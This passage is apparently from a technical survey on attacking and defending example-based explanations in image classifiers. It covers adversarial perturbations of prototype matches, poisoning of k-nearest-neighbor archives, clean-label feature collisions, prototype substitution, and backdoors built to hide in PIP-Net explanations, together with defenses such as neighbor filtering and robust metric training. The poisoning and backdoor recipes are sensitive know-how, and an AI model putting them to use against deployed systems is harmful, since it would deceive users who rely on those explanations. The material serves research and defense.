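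The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 77 steps out of 255, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit common for photographs. Researchers often allow this much on handwritten digits because the strokes stay legible when black pixels turn dark gray and white pixels turn light gray. A person comparing the original and altered images could still notice the difference. The result shows that an attack can change the closest prototype without changing the predicted label, but not that an imperceptible change is enough to do so.

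PrototypeDL can also pass a stability test and still give unstable explanations. The design rules for self-explaining models require the weights θ to change little when the concepts change little. PrototypeDL meets this requirement because its weights are constant. But the requirement doesn't limit how much the concepts themselves change when someone alters the pixels, and Zheng and colleagues exploited that omission.

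### Moving a prototype's match within a photograph

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, used the smaller budget of 8/255 on photographs of birds. Their target was ProtoPNet, a network whose prototypes are patches of training images. It divides an image into a grid of patches, gives each patch an embedding and computes its similarity to each prototype as:

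similarity = log( (d + 1) / (d + η) )

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and η is a small constant. The highest similarity anywhere in the image becomes the prototype's score. The network then displays the prototype beside the matching region, for example a bird's head from the training set beside the head of the bird in the query.

The attack raises a prototype's similarity at a location the attacker chooses and lowers it at the original location. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the unaltered photograph but matched the stomach, with a higher score, in the altered one. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the perturbation as imperceptible. They consider a similarity of 4 or more very high, and some false matches reached that level. Ignoring η, a score of 4 means the embeddings are only about 0.019 apart.

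The objective contains no label term. Instead, the researchers considered only images that the network classified correctly before and after the change. They tried to move each of the five strongest prototypes in 200 correctly classified images, and counted an image as a success if at least one prototype ended up with a higher similarity somewhere other than its original place. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

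This criterion is lenient because only one of five prototypes has to meet it, and the new location does not have to look absurd to a person. The attack also keeps the same prototype and changes which part of the query it supposedly resembles, so the rates do not measure how often an attacker can replace one displayed training patch with another.

Adversarial training cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

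A second experiment involved no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet after heavily compressing the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species with JPEG, a common file format that discards fine detail. They then gave the network a compressed test image of one of those species, noted which prototype scored highest, and repeated the test with the uncompressed version. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but in their examples that prototype's score dropped sharply and other prototypes generally ranked highest instead.

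The predicted label did not stay fixed in this experiment. ResNet-18's accuracy was 80.2% on a test set compressed in the same way as the training set, and 44.8% on the original images. If accuracy stayed at about 80% for the 100 species whose training images were not compressed, those species account for 40 of the 44.8 points, and the network misclassified most uncompressed images of the other species. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about label-preserving attacks, but it shows that a prototype can score highly because of compression traces that are not visible in the displayed patches. Compressing random training images from every species made the scores much steadier but not completely stable.

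### Changing scores from outside the highlighted region

A user who sees a box around the bird's head will assume the prototype's score comes from the pixels inside it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each image, they found the strongest prototype, drew its box in the usual way and used PGD to lower the prototype's score by changing only pixels outside the box. This attack can work because each patch embedding in a deep network also depends on surrounding parts of the image.

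They tested four prototype networks with ResNet-34 encoders on the same bird photographs:

| Network | Box moved | Score lost | Wrong-class prototypes that overtook it | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |

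The "box moved" column gives the average share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies outside their overlap. In ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 prototypes from wrong classes overtook the prototype that had been strongest, although nothing inside that prototype's box changed.

Sacha and colleagues did not require the predicted label to stay the same. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell by 8.2 points, so most correct predictions stayed correct, but the averages mix those images with the ones whose labels changed. The perturbation budget was also large, at up to 0.4 per pixel value over 40 steps. The results are best read as measuring how much the explanation depends on pixels it does not highlight.

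Sacha and colleagues reduced that dependence by training ProtoPNet to give similar scores with and without the area outside the box, and by masking random parts of the training images. The score loss fell from 23.7% to 1.7% and the number of overtaking prototypes from 13.5 to 1.6, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 76.5%. ProtoPool hardly improved. The test covers only changes outside the box, so an attacker who can alter the whole image might still succeed.

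More recent evaluations of prototype networks also check stability, but often with weaker changes to the image. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced a score that measures whether a prototype still marks the same body part in a perturbed image. *Tell me why* (2025) adapted the score to prototype networks built on large pretrained encoders, using noise too faint for people to see. Unoptimized noise mostly cancels out in the embedding, so a good stability score is little evidence that a network can withstand an attacker.

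### The missing measurement for retrieval classifiers

No published study appears to measure how many of an image's k nearest neighbors an attacker can replace in a whole-image retrieval classifier without changing the predicted label. The available evidence comes from prototype networks and influence rankings. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists manipulation tests mainly for feature attributions, which score parts of the input, but notes that researchers could easily adapt the tests to other explanations.

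Studies of prototype networks may also ignore the explanation. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) mentions the hypothesis that these networks resist attack better because an attacker would have to manipulate the explanation too. It found a prototype network as vulnerable as ordinary networks on images of ballots, but compared them only on accuracy. *Birds look like cars* (2025) targets the explanation, but does so by editing the model to replace its prototypes.

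Older results suggest that a label-preserving attack on whole-image neighbors would work. The images that Sabour and colleagues altered usually acquired both the guide image's nearest neighbors and its label. A guide from the same class as the original photograph should therefore change the altered image's neighbors but not its label. This is still a prediction, based on convolutional networks from before 2017.

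A direct test would need to measure the overlap between the neighbor lists before and after the attack, the share of images that kept their predicted label, and the same figures for random noise. Overlap alone could exaggerate the damage, because in an archive full of near-duplicates, an attack might replace every neighbor with a picture that a user could not tell from the original.

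## Tampering with the stored cases or the model

An attacker can also add cases to the archive or edit the network's weights without changing the query. Ordinary photographs can then retrieve the wrong neighbors, and inspecting the query will reveal nothing unusual. The candidate attack, which perturbs an existing stored item to change its rank, is a limited version of this. Inserting new cases or rewriting weights gives the attacker much more control.

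### How an inserted case captures a query

With k = 1, any case that the attacker inserts closer to the query than its nearest stored case becomes the new nearest neighbor and determines the label. The positions where this works form a ball around the query, which Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the query's influencing region.

When more neighbors vote, the attacker may need several copies. In the earlier fox example (two red foxes, then three coyotes, with equal votes), inserting one red fox closer than the fifth neighbor pushes out a coyote and gives red fox three votes to two. To get the label "wolf", the attacker needs three wolves closer than the third neighbor, because two would only tie with the foxes. For odd k, (k + 1)/2 copies are always enough.

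Changing the explanation without changing the label can be just as easy. If the attacker inserts a coyote closer to the query than the fifth neighbor, it appears in the list and the label stays coyote. To replace the whole list, the attacker must insert five coyotes closer than the original nearest neighbor.

### One inserted case for many queries

An attacker can easily capture a single query by placing a case exactly at its embedding. Capturing many queries with few insertions is harder. For k = 1, an inserted case captures every query whose ball contains it, so the best location is the point inside the most balls. Vartanian and colleagues prove that finding this location is NP-hard even with k = 1 and a single insertion, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

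The proof starts from a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. Finding the largest group of nodes with no links between them is NP-hard. The proof turns each of the d nodes into a ball and each link into d identical balls. It arranges them so that the balls for two linked nodes and for their link overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three. A location inside both nodes' balls therefore misses the d balls for their link, which is at least as many as it could gain from all the node balls together. The best location lies in every link ball and in as many node balls as possible, and those nodes form the largest group with no links between them.

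This result gives a defender little protection because it concerns the worst case, and an attacker can settle for a good location instead of the best one. The researchers' single-point algorithm, CHOPPA, looks for groups of balls that share a common point, starting with single balls, then pairs, triples and larger groups. A group can share a point only if every smaller group within it does, so the algorithm can rule out many combinations early. A complete search can still take exponential time, but the algorithm keeps the best location found so far, so the attacker can stop at any time.

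To insert several cases, a greedy version runs CHOPPA, adds the resulting case in as many copies as necessary, and repeats until the budget runs out. If every single-point search finds the optimum, the greedy attack captures at least this fraction of the queries that the best possible attack would capture:

(1 / ⌈k/2⌉) · (1 − 1/e)

That is about 63% for k = 1 and 21% for k = 5.

### The effect of dimension

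The attack works better in higher dimensions. With random, normally distributed data and Euclidean distance, the best single insertion captured an average of 27% of ten target queries in two dimensions and 100% in 32 dimensions. This is probably because, in high dimensions, a case near the center of the data is closer to most queries than most genuine cases are. In 32 dimensions, a typical point is about √32 ≈ 5.7 from the center, but two typical points are about √64 = 8 apart. If the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, the attacker can't place a case at the exact center but can still aim for the average direction of the targets.

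Vartanian and colleagues also attacked one-neighbor classifiers on MNIST digits (784 dimensions, 10,000 stored cases) and on smartphone recordings of human activity (561 dimensions, 6,000 stored cases). Each attack targeted 50 queries, and ten insertions changed the labels of more than half of them on both datasets.

They then tried a defense based on principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. It made the attack less efficient but did not stop it. Reducing MNIST to 32 dimensions lowered the attack's success by 26% for one insertion and 12% for twenty, while the classifier's error rose only from 10.2% to 10.3%. For the activity recordings, success fell by 8% to 11%, but the error rose from 8.7% to 11.1%. Reducing the data further made the classifier much worse, with an error of 20.1% on MNIST at eight dimensions.

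These experiments used raw features, not learned embeddings, and assumed a powerful attacker who knew every stored case and could insert any feature vector with any label. A planted "digit" therefore didn't have to look like one. In a system that displays the retrieved neighbors, a strange picture or an obviously wrong label could expose the attack.

### Correctly labeled images that collide with a target

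Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker doesn't need false labels. The attacker picks a target image t, such as a fish, and a base image b from another class, such as a dog. The poison p is an altered dog picture with nearly the same embedding as the fish:

p = the image x that minimizes ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

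Here φ is the encoder, and β controls how closely the poison must resemble the base image. Each round of optimization moves the embedding toward the target and then pulls the pixels back toward the base. A person who labels the result correctly calls it a dog. The attacker can post the picture online and wait for someone to collect it for a dataset.

This feature collision uses the same idea as Sabour and colleagues' attack, but the attacker puts the altered image in the training data instead of using it as the query. If the altered image is also added to the archive searched for neighbors, a search with the unaltered fish photograph will return the dog.

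Shafahi and colleagues tested a retrained classifier rather than a neighbor vote. They kept the Inception v3 encoder fixed and retrained its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 1,800 clean images and one poisoned image. The classifier mislabeled the target in all 1,099 trials, with a median confidence of 99.6%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The attack also succeeded every time when each pixel value could change by at most 2 out of 255.

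The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. An attack on a one-neighbor classifier would not depend on this. Shafahi and colleagues aimed to bring each poison within 3 units of its target, the smallest distance between any two training images. A poison that close would probably be the target's nearest neighbor.

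The collision can disappear if the victim retrains the whole encoder. In experiments with a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, retraining moved a single poison back among the other images of its own class, and the attack failed. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into 50 different base images at 30% opacity. Retraining then moved the target toward the poisons' class, and the attack succeeded in about 60% of trials that aimed to have a bird classified as a dog.

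An archive is most exposed when its operator uses a fixed public encoder, because the attacker can compute a collision between embeddings in advance. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's weights but not the training data. Later attacks require less knowledge. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes poisons that work on unknown networks, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reports success even when the victim trains a network from scratch.

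### Filtering the archive by its own neighbors

If an image of a dog lies among images of fish in the embedding space, its label differs from its neighbors' labels. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to find poisoned images before training. Its filter removes each training image whose label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbors.

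The filter was tested on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons for CIFAR-10. With k = 5,000, it removed 799 of the 800 poisons and only 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks succeeded afterwards. Removing the 1% of images farthest from their class centers caught only 395 of the 800. The filter also removed all 510 poisons made with Zhu's method, which surrounds the target with several poisons instead of colliding with it, but it discarded 4.3% of the clean images.

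Poisoned images can be each other's neighbors, so if k is too small, they can form a majority in a neighborhood. They cannot do so if k is more than twice their number. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. Much larger values discard too many clean images. The filter also became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others, but copying that class's images until the sizes matched restored its performance.

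An attacker can still overwhelm the filter. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that most poisons pass when they outnumber the images in the target's class. The filter also works less well when the target belongs to none of the training classes, because no cluster of clean images surrounds it. In one of that paper's experiments, stopping the attack completely required k > 150 and removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

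The filter checks only labels, which is a more basic limitation for neighbor explanations. If an attacker plants a coyote example near other coyotes so that it appears as an explanation, the filter keeps it because its label matches those of its neighbors.

### Replacing bird prototypes with car patches

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek edit the reference cases inside ProtoViT, a prototype network that recognizes bird species. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer, which gives each patch of an image its own embedding. Each reference case, or prototype, consists of up to four patch embeddings. The network adds up their cosine similarities to the best-matching patches of the query, so the score for a four-patch prototype can range from −4 to 4.

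During training, ProtoViT replaces each learned prototype with the closest embedding from a real training image, which gives it a picture to display. The attack repeats this step with the wrong pictures:

1. Compute patch embeddings for 8,144 photographs of cars.
2. For each bird prototype, find the car patches with the highest similarity.
3. Overwrite the prototype with the embeddings of those patches.
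4. Retrain the last layer, which turns similarities into scores for bird species.

Baniecki and Biecek compared this with a simpler baseline that uses car pictures for the replacement step during training and assigns the cars to bird species at random. They also swapped in patches from 13 bird species that are not in the original dataset. The table shows accuracy on bird photographs for three encoders.

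| Encoder | Original prototypes | Trained with car prototypes | Car patches swapped in | Unfamiliar birds swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

The substitution lowered the CaiT model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 85.7%, which is almost identical to the 85.8% that ProtoViT's designers originally reported. Someone who checked only accuracy would have little reason to suspect tampering. The smallest model, DeiT-Tiny, lost 6.7 points. The simpler baseline did much worse for all three encoders, so the match between old and new prototypes matters.

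The attack works because the last layer receives only similarity scores, not the pictures. Replacing a bird patch with a car patch that has a similar embedding changes the scores little, and retraining the last layer can correct much of the remaining error. The altered network matched a bird's eye to a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4, and matched blue feathers to blue bodywork.

A car is an obviously wrong explanation for a bird, although this may be hard to see in small patches. The swap with unfamiliar birds is probably more deceptive, since a user would need to know the species to notice it. Neither experiment tested whether people would notice the swaps. The results also give overall accuracy, not the share of photographs that kept the same predicted label, so they only approximate how well the attack preserves predictions.

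This procedure does not work on PIP-Net, another prototype network, because PIP-Net never replaces its prototypes with the embeddings of training patches and so has no stored patch embeddings to overwrite. Its prototypes are outputs of the encoder, and a later search illustrates each one with the image patches that activate it most strongly. An attacker who controlled the images available to that search could still change what users see without affecting the predictions.

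### Backdoors that hide in the explanation

PIP-Net is vulnerable to backdoors, in this case triggered by a small pattern in one corner of the image. The explanation could reveal an ordinary backdoor by highlighting the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek describe two kinds of backdoor that avoid this. A *disguising* backdoor keeps the explanation close to the original, while a *red herring* backdoor makes the explanation show different, distracting evidence.

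The attacker starts with a trained network and makes a copy of each training image with a trigger and the opposite label. Retraining then minimizes:

loss = λ₁ · C + λ₂ · A(clean) + λ₃ · A(triggered) + λ₄ · U(clean) + λ₅ · U(triggered)

The terms have the following purposes:

- C is the classification error. It requires correct labels for clean images and wrong labels for images with a trigger.
- A(clean) keeps the new network's embedding of each clean image close to the original network's embedding.
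- A(triggered) keeps the new embedding of the triggered image close to the original embedding of the same image without the trigger.
- The two U terms keep all the prototypes in use, so that the network cannot settle on a trivial solution.

The five weights are 0.5, 2, 4, 0.10 and 0.20 for the disguising backdoor, and 0.5, 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.25 for the red herring. The main difference is λ₃, which is the largest weight in the disguising backdoor and zero in the red herring. Setting it to zero lets the explanation change, but the attacker doesn't choose what the distracting explanation will show.

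PIP-Net computes its label from the prototype scores, so an attack that changes the label must also change at least one score. The attack succeeds if that change doesn't look suspicious. In one example, the label changed after the attack added a single plausible prototype to the explanation.

The experiments used two tasks, classifying photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2019 as benign or malignant and classifying bone X-rays from MURA as normal or abnormal. The attacker used four triggers, each of which could appear in any corner of the image. The table gives the ranges across both tasks and three encoders. Misalignment measures how far the explanation moved from the original network's, and the last row divides its value for triggered images by its value for clean ones.

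| | Disguising | Red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost (points) | 0.1 to 5.3 | 0 to 6.4 |
| Triggered images whose label changed | 74.6% to 91.0% | 77.9% to 97.3% |
| Misalignment ratio | 1.1 to 1.6, average 1.3 | 4.5 to 88, average 26 |

The trigger changed the label about 85% of the time across both attacks. ConvNeXt-T, the newest encoder, was the easiest to attack. With the red herring backdoor, it lost no measurable accuracy on skin lesions, but the trigger changed 97.3% of the labels. The 6.4-point loss occurred with ResNet-18 on X-rays, where accuracy varied widely between repeated runs.

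The ratio varies widely between encoders, and the average of 26 comes mostly from two ConvNeXt results. Misalignment also doesn't directly measure whether a person would see the trigger in the explanation. The example images include failures in which the network highlighted the trigger, usually for one particular pattern or corner, but Baniecki and Biecek do not count these failures.

Inspecting the network's prototypes would not reliably expose the backdoor, because their pictures come from images without triggers and look normal. PIP-Net is designed to abstain on unfamiliar images, but that may not help either. When Baniecki and Biecek gave their medical networks photographs of birds, the networks accepted about 65% of them as familiar.

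### Whether named concepts resist better

Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models should resist these attacks better. Such a model first predicts named attributes, such as a bird's wing color, and then computes the class from them. Training uses labels for the attributes, so there are no unlabeled prototypes for an attacker to replace with car patches. A backdoor might also be easier to notice, because a user can check "white wings" against the picture more easily than they can interpret an unnamed highlighted region.

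They did not test this argument, and it depends on reliable concept labels. Some recent models generate their concepts automatically, and Baniecki and Biecek suggest that an attacker could target that process instead. Concept models can also have hundreds of attributes, too many for most users to check.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already described a backdoor attack on concept bottleneck models in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, although Baniecki and Biecek knew of none. The attacker selects concepts that matter little for a target class and sets them all to 1 in some training examples, or to 0 if most concepts in the dataset are normally 1. The attacker also changes those examples' labels to the target class, so the model learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defense against the same threat.

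This attack shows that a model with named concepts can still have a backdoor, but it does not refute the comparison with prototype networks. The trigger is a pattern of concept values, not of pixels. To use it, the attacker must either change the values after the model predicts them or find an image that produces the whole pattern. The attack leaves open whether a visible patch in the image could change the class while the concepts still look plausible.

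### The access each attack needs and the checks that could reveal it

The attacks in this section require very different levels of access. Posting a picture online may be enough for a feature collision, but replacing prototypes requires permission to edit the network. Of the checks in the table, only the neighbor filter is based on experiments, and the rest are inferred from how the attacks work.

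| Attack | Access it needs | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting arbitrary cases | Write access to the archive and its labels, and knowledge of the stored cases | Recompute each embedding from its picture, and look for cases that appear in unusually many neighbor lists |
| Feature collision | A way to contribute images, and knowledge of the encoder's weights | Compare each label with the labels of nearby cases |
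| Prototype substitution | Write access to the prototypes and last layer, and data for retraining | Confirm that every prototype matches a patch in the approved training set |
| Backdoor in PIP-Net | Control over training or later retraining | Compare the network with a trusted earlier copy, on images with and without possible triggers |

Recomputing embeddings detects a stored vector that doesn't match its picture. It won't detect a feature collision, because the altered picture does produce the stored embedding. A second encoder might, since many perturbations lose their effect on another network. It would then place an altered picture of a dog near other dogs, unless the attacker had designed the poison to transfer between encoders.

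A case that captures many queries should also appear in unusually many explanations. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) measured how often each training example appears. They found that a few ambiguous pictures dominate the explanations from several methods that rank training examples by influence, even without an attack. With five examples per explanation, one method drew on only 1.7% of the training set. Frequent appearance is therefore a reason to investigate a case but doesn't prove tampering, and the operator should compare the case's frequency with records from before the latest additions. Counting appearances will not reveal a collision aimed at one query.

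To detect prototype substitution, an operator can recompute the patch embeddings of the approved training images and check that each prototype exactly matches one of them. Prototypes taken from cars or unfamiliar birds should fail this test, even if they look plausible to a user. A simpler method is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short file fingerprints that change whenever the file does. This also detects later changes to the encoder, the last layer or the archive, but it works only if the operator recorded the hashes before the attack.

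Backdoors are hardest to find when the attacker controlled the original training, because there may be no clean copy of the model to compare against. Testing for triggers requires guessing what they look like. Baniecki and Biecek note that medical images contain incidental features that networks learn to use, and an attacker could use one of these as a trigger. If the operator can obtain the retraining data, the neighbor filter may help, because a trusted encoder would probably place a triggered image near others with its original label. But a supplier who planted the backdoor is unlikely to include the triggered images in that data.

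## Training encoders to resist neighbor attacks

If an encoder reacts strongly to small pixel changes, a perturbed query can retrieve the wrong neighbors even when no one has tampered with the archive or the model. Robust metric training aims to reduce this sensitivity by perturbing the training images as an attacker would, then adjusting the weights so that the perturbed images still land near their own class. In the experiments below, the share of attacked photographs that retrieve the right class rises from nearly zero to between 4% and 79%, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget. The training is much less effective at keeping the retrieved neighbors the same.

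### The worst triplet within the budget

Robust training lowers the triplet loss on the worst versions of the training images that the budget allows:

minimize over the encoder's weights: the average over triplets (a, p, n) of

max over r_a, r_p, r_n of max(0, d(a + r_a, p + r_p) − d(a + r_a, n + r_n) + m)

As before, a, p and n are the anchor, positive and negative, and m is the margin. d is the unsquared Euclidean distance between embeddings, and each perturbation r stays within the budget. Ke (2025) writes the problem this way, with a slightly different loss, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*. In practice, training alternates between using PGD to search for the worst perturbations and updating the weights once. Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with eight steps takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary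 training.

Training a robust encoder is harder than training a robust classifier. A classifier's loss compares the output for one image with a fixed label, whereas a triplet loss compares an image's embedding with those of other images, which change during training and can also be attacked. Suppose an attack can move each embedding by up to 0.1. Perturbing only the anchor can worsen the difference between its distances to the positive and negative images by at most 0.2, but perturbing all three images can worsen it by 0.4, twice the usual margin.

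Panum and colleagues trained on batches of 112 images, two from each class, so each image belongs to 330 of the 12,320 possible triplets in a batch. The most direct formulation would find one perturbation for every image in the dataset to jointly maximize the total loss, but they considered this computationally prohibitive. They instead attack each pair or triplet separately and perturb only one of its members. They also propose a version that keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds the penalty λ · max d(x + r, x), which directly limits how far a perturbation can move an embedding.

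### Embedding collapse

The min-max objective has a bad solution in which the encoder gives every image nearly the same embedding. All distances are then close to zero, so with a margin of 0.2 every triplet has a loss of about 0 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, and perturbations can barely raise it.

A useful encoder, by contrast, might place the positive at distance 0.5 from the anchor and the negative at 0.9, giving a loss of zero on the clean triplet. If an attack moves the positive out to 0.8 and the negative in to 0.5, the loss becomes 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. The collapsed encoder's attacked loss is lower, at 0.2, although it cannot tell a fox from a coyote. To get below 0.2, an encoder must, roughly speaking, keep positives closer than negatives even after the attack. Few encoders can do this early in training, so strong attacks at that stage risk causing collapse.

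Zhou and Patel, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (2022), report a collapsed encoder trained on the CUB bird photographs. An encoder trained without attacks reached 53.9% recall at 1, the share of queries whose nearest retrieved item has the correct class. The encoder trained on perturbed triplets that were too hard reached 0.8%, and the strongest attack moved its embeddings by 0.000.

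### A score that averages many attacks

An encoder that resists one attack may fail against another. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed the empirical robustness score (ERS), the average of ten results on a scale from 0 to 100. The results come from nine white-box attacks:

- Four candidate and query attacks raise or lower an item's rank. The less the rank changes, the higher the score.
- A targeted mismatch attack moves the query's embedding toward that of a random image. The score falls as their cosine similarity rises.
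- An embedding-shift attack moves the query's embedding as far as possible from where it started. It gives two scores, one for the distance moved and one for the R@1 that remains.
- Two misranking attacks try to make an item of the wrong class the nearest. The score for each is the remaining R@1.
- A translocation attack tries to push the original nearest item down the list. The score is the share of queries for which that item stays among the four nearest.

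Only the translocation attack tests whether a particular neighbor survives. It makes up a tenth of the ERS, so an encoder can score high while its neighbors remain easy to replace.

A collapsed encoder can also have a high ERS. The collapsed bird encoder scored 29.7, about the same as a useful encoder from the same experiments, which scored 29.6 with an R@1 of 38.4%. The collapsed encoder got the maximum score for embedding movement because its embeddings did not move. It also kept the original nearest item among the first four for 14.1% of queries, more than any useful encoder Zhou and Patel trained on these photographs. The ERS is therefore meaningful only alongside R@1 on unaltered images.

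These attacks are adaptive against adversarial training because the defense changes only the encoder's weights, which a white-box attacker knows, so there is no separate component to bypass. An attack can still be too weak, for example if it takes too few steps or optimizes a poor objective. The standard ERS evaluation uses 32 PGD steps.

### Embedding-shift and anti-collapse training

The first defense from Zhou and colleagues, the embedding-shifted triplet (EST), perturbs each of the three images to move its embedding as far as possible from its original position, in any direction, rather than to maximize the triplet loss. It then trains the encoder on the perturbed images with the usual triplet loss. This did not cause collapse, but a perturbed image can land near an unrelated class, so that the weight update pushes it the wrong way. A difficult triplet can also become easy by accident,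 in which case its loss is zero and the encoder learns nothing from it.

On the bird photographs, EST with 32 PGD steps reduced clean R@1 from 53.9% to 8.5% and raised the ERS only from 3.8 to 5.3. Leaving the anchor unperturbed made the updates more stable and raised the ERS to 26.6, but clean R@1 was only 13.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried penalizing the embedding shift directly, much as Panum and colleagues did. For Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, the penalty cut the largest shift the attack could find to an average of 0.022. The targeted mismatch attack still reached a cosine similarity of 0.964 with random images, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.27. Since the attack could move an embedding only about 0.02, random pictures must already have been nearly that close before the attack. Because the embeddings were so crowded, even this small shift lowered R@1 from 71.2% to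 51.4%. A small embedding shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the distances between stored cases are also known.

Their next defense, the anti-collapse triplet (ACT), gives the perturbation a direction. It leaves the anchor alone and perturbs the positive and the negative so that their embeddings approach each other:

(r_p, r_n) = the perturbations that minimize d(p + r_p, n + r_n)

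Training then uses the triplet loss to separate the positive and negative examples again. If the attack brings them together completely, they are equally far from the anchor and the loss is exactly the margin, 0.2. A collapsed encoder would have the same loss, so collapsing no longer gives an advantage. With ACT, clean R@1 on the bird photographs was 27.5% and the ERS was 33.9.

### Perturbing only the positive

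Panum and colleagues kept much more of the clean accuracy, but against attacks limited to smaller perturbations. They perturbed only the positive, because moving negatives too close to the anchor can destabilize training. To save time, they replaced PGD during training with a single gradient step from a random starting point.

The experiments used ResNet-50 encoders and two losses. The contrastive loss pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes pairs from different classes apart, without forming triplets. The table shows R@1 before and after a five-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

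| Photographs | Loss | Ordinary training: clean, attacked | Robust training: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Contrastive | 59.1%, 3.9% | 58.2%, 20.3% |
| Birds (CUB) | Triplet | 59.3%, 4.0% | 53.4%, 16.9% |
| Cars (CARS196) | Contrastive | 74.0%, 1.4% | 72.1%, 35.7% |
| Cars (CARS196) | Triplet | 74.0%, 0.7% | 71.9%, 36.2% |
| Products (SOP) | Contrastive | 71.8%, 0.7% | 66.7%, 53.6% |
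| Products (SOP) | Triplet | 69.6%, 0.2% | 64.0%, 39.3% |

Robust training lowered clean R@1 by 0.9 to 5.9 points. On screenshots of phishing websites, the robustly trained contrastive encoder from Panum and colleagues had an R@1 of 56.7% under attack. Under the same attack, R@1 was 42.8% for VisualPhishNet, an earlier encoder whose designers had tried to make it robust.

The attack had full access to the trained encoder and used a metric-learning loss, but it ran for only five steps. The robust encoders' scores could therefore be too high, especially since the attack did not reduce even the undefended bird encoders' scores to zero. R@1 also counts a bird query as correct if the attack replaces its nearest neighbor with another bird of the same species.

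### Choosing how hard the attack should be

Zhou and Patel returned to the min-max objective but stopped the attack early. They define the hardness of a triplet as

H = d(a, p) − d(a, n)

which runs from −2 to 2 for embeddings of length 1. Their method, hardness manipulation, perturbs all three images until H reaches a chosen target T. If T equals the triplet's original hardness, this is ordinary training, and if T = 2, it is the full min-max problem. The perturbation moves in the same direction as an attack that maximizes the loss, so it wastes no steps on embedding movements that do not make the triplet harder.

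The target can be the hardness of another, moderately difficult triplet, but such triplets become easier as the encoder improves, and the attack weakens with them. Zhou and Patel therefore also tried a gradual schedule. With their settings, it simplifies to:

T = −min(loss in the previous iteration, 0.2)

Early in training, the loss is large and T is −0.2, which corresponds to a triplet loss of zero, so the attack does very little. If the loss falls to 0.05, T rises to −0.05 and a perturbed triplet can have a loss of 0.15. The target loss and the previous loss add up to 0.2, so they balance at about 0.1 each. This agrees with the researchers' observation that T rarely rose above −0.1.

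The schedule improved only slightly on a well-chosen constant target. With eight PGD steps on the bird photographs, it gave a clean R@1 of 38.0% and an ERS of 32.4, while a constant target of −0.1 gave 36.8% and 33.8. A constant target of 0 produced the collapsed encoder described earlier.

Zhou and Patel added a term for the structure within each class:

λ · max(0, d(a, a′) − d(a, p))

where a′ is the perturbed anchor. It penalizes a perturbation that moves the anchor farther than the distance to the positive. This matters for neighbor explanations because the swap distances between cases of one class may be small. However, the term compares the shift with the distance to a neighbor, not with the much smaller gaps that can separate one neighbor from the next, so the order can still change.

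CA-TRIDE (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) continues this line of work. According to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026), CA-TRIDE perturbs the anchor separately from the other images and adjusts the perturbation based on how close the encoder is to collapse.

### Results at the same budget

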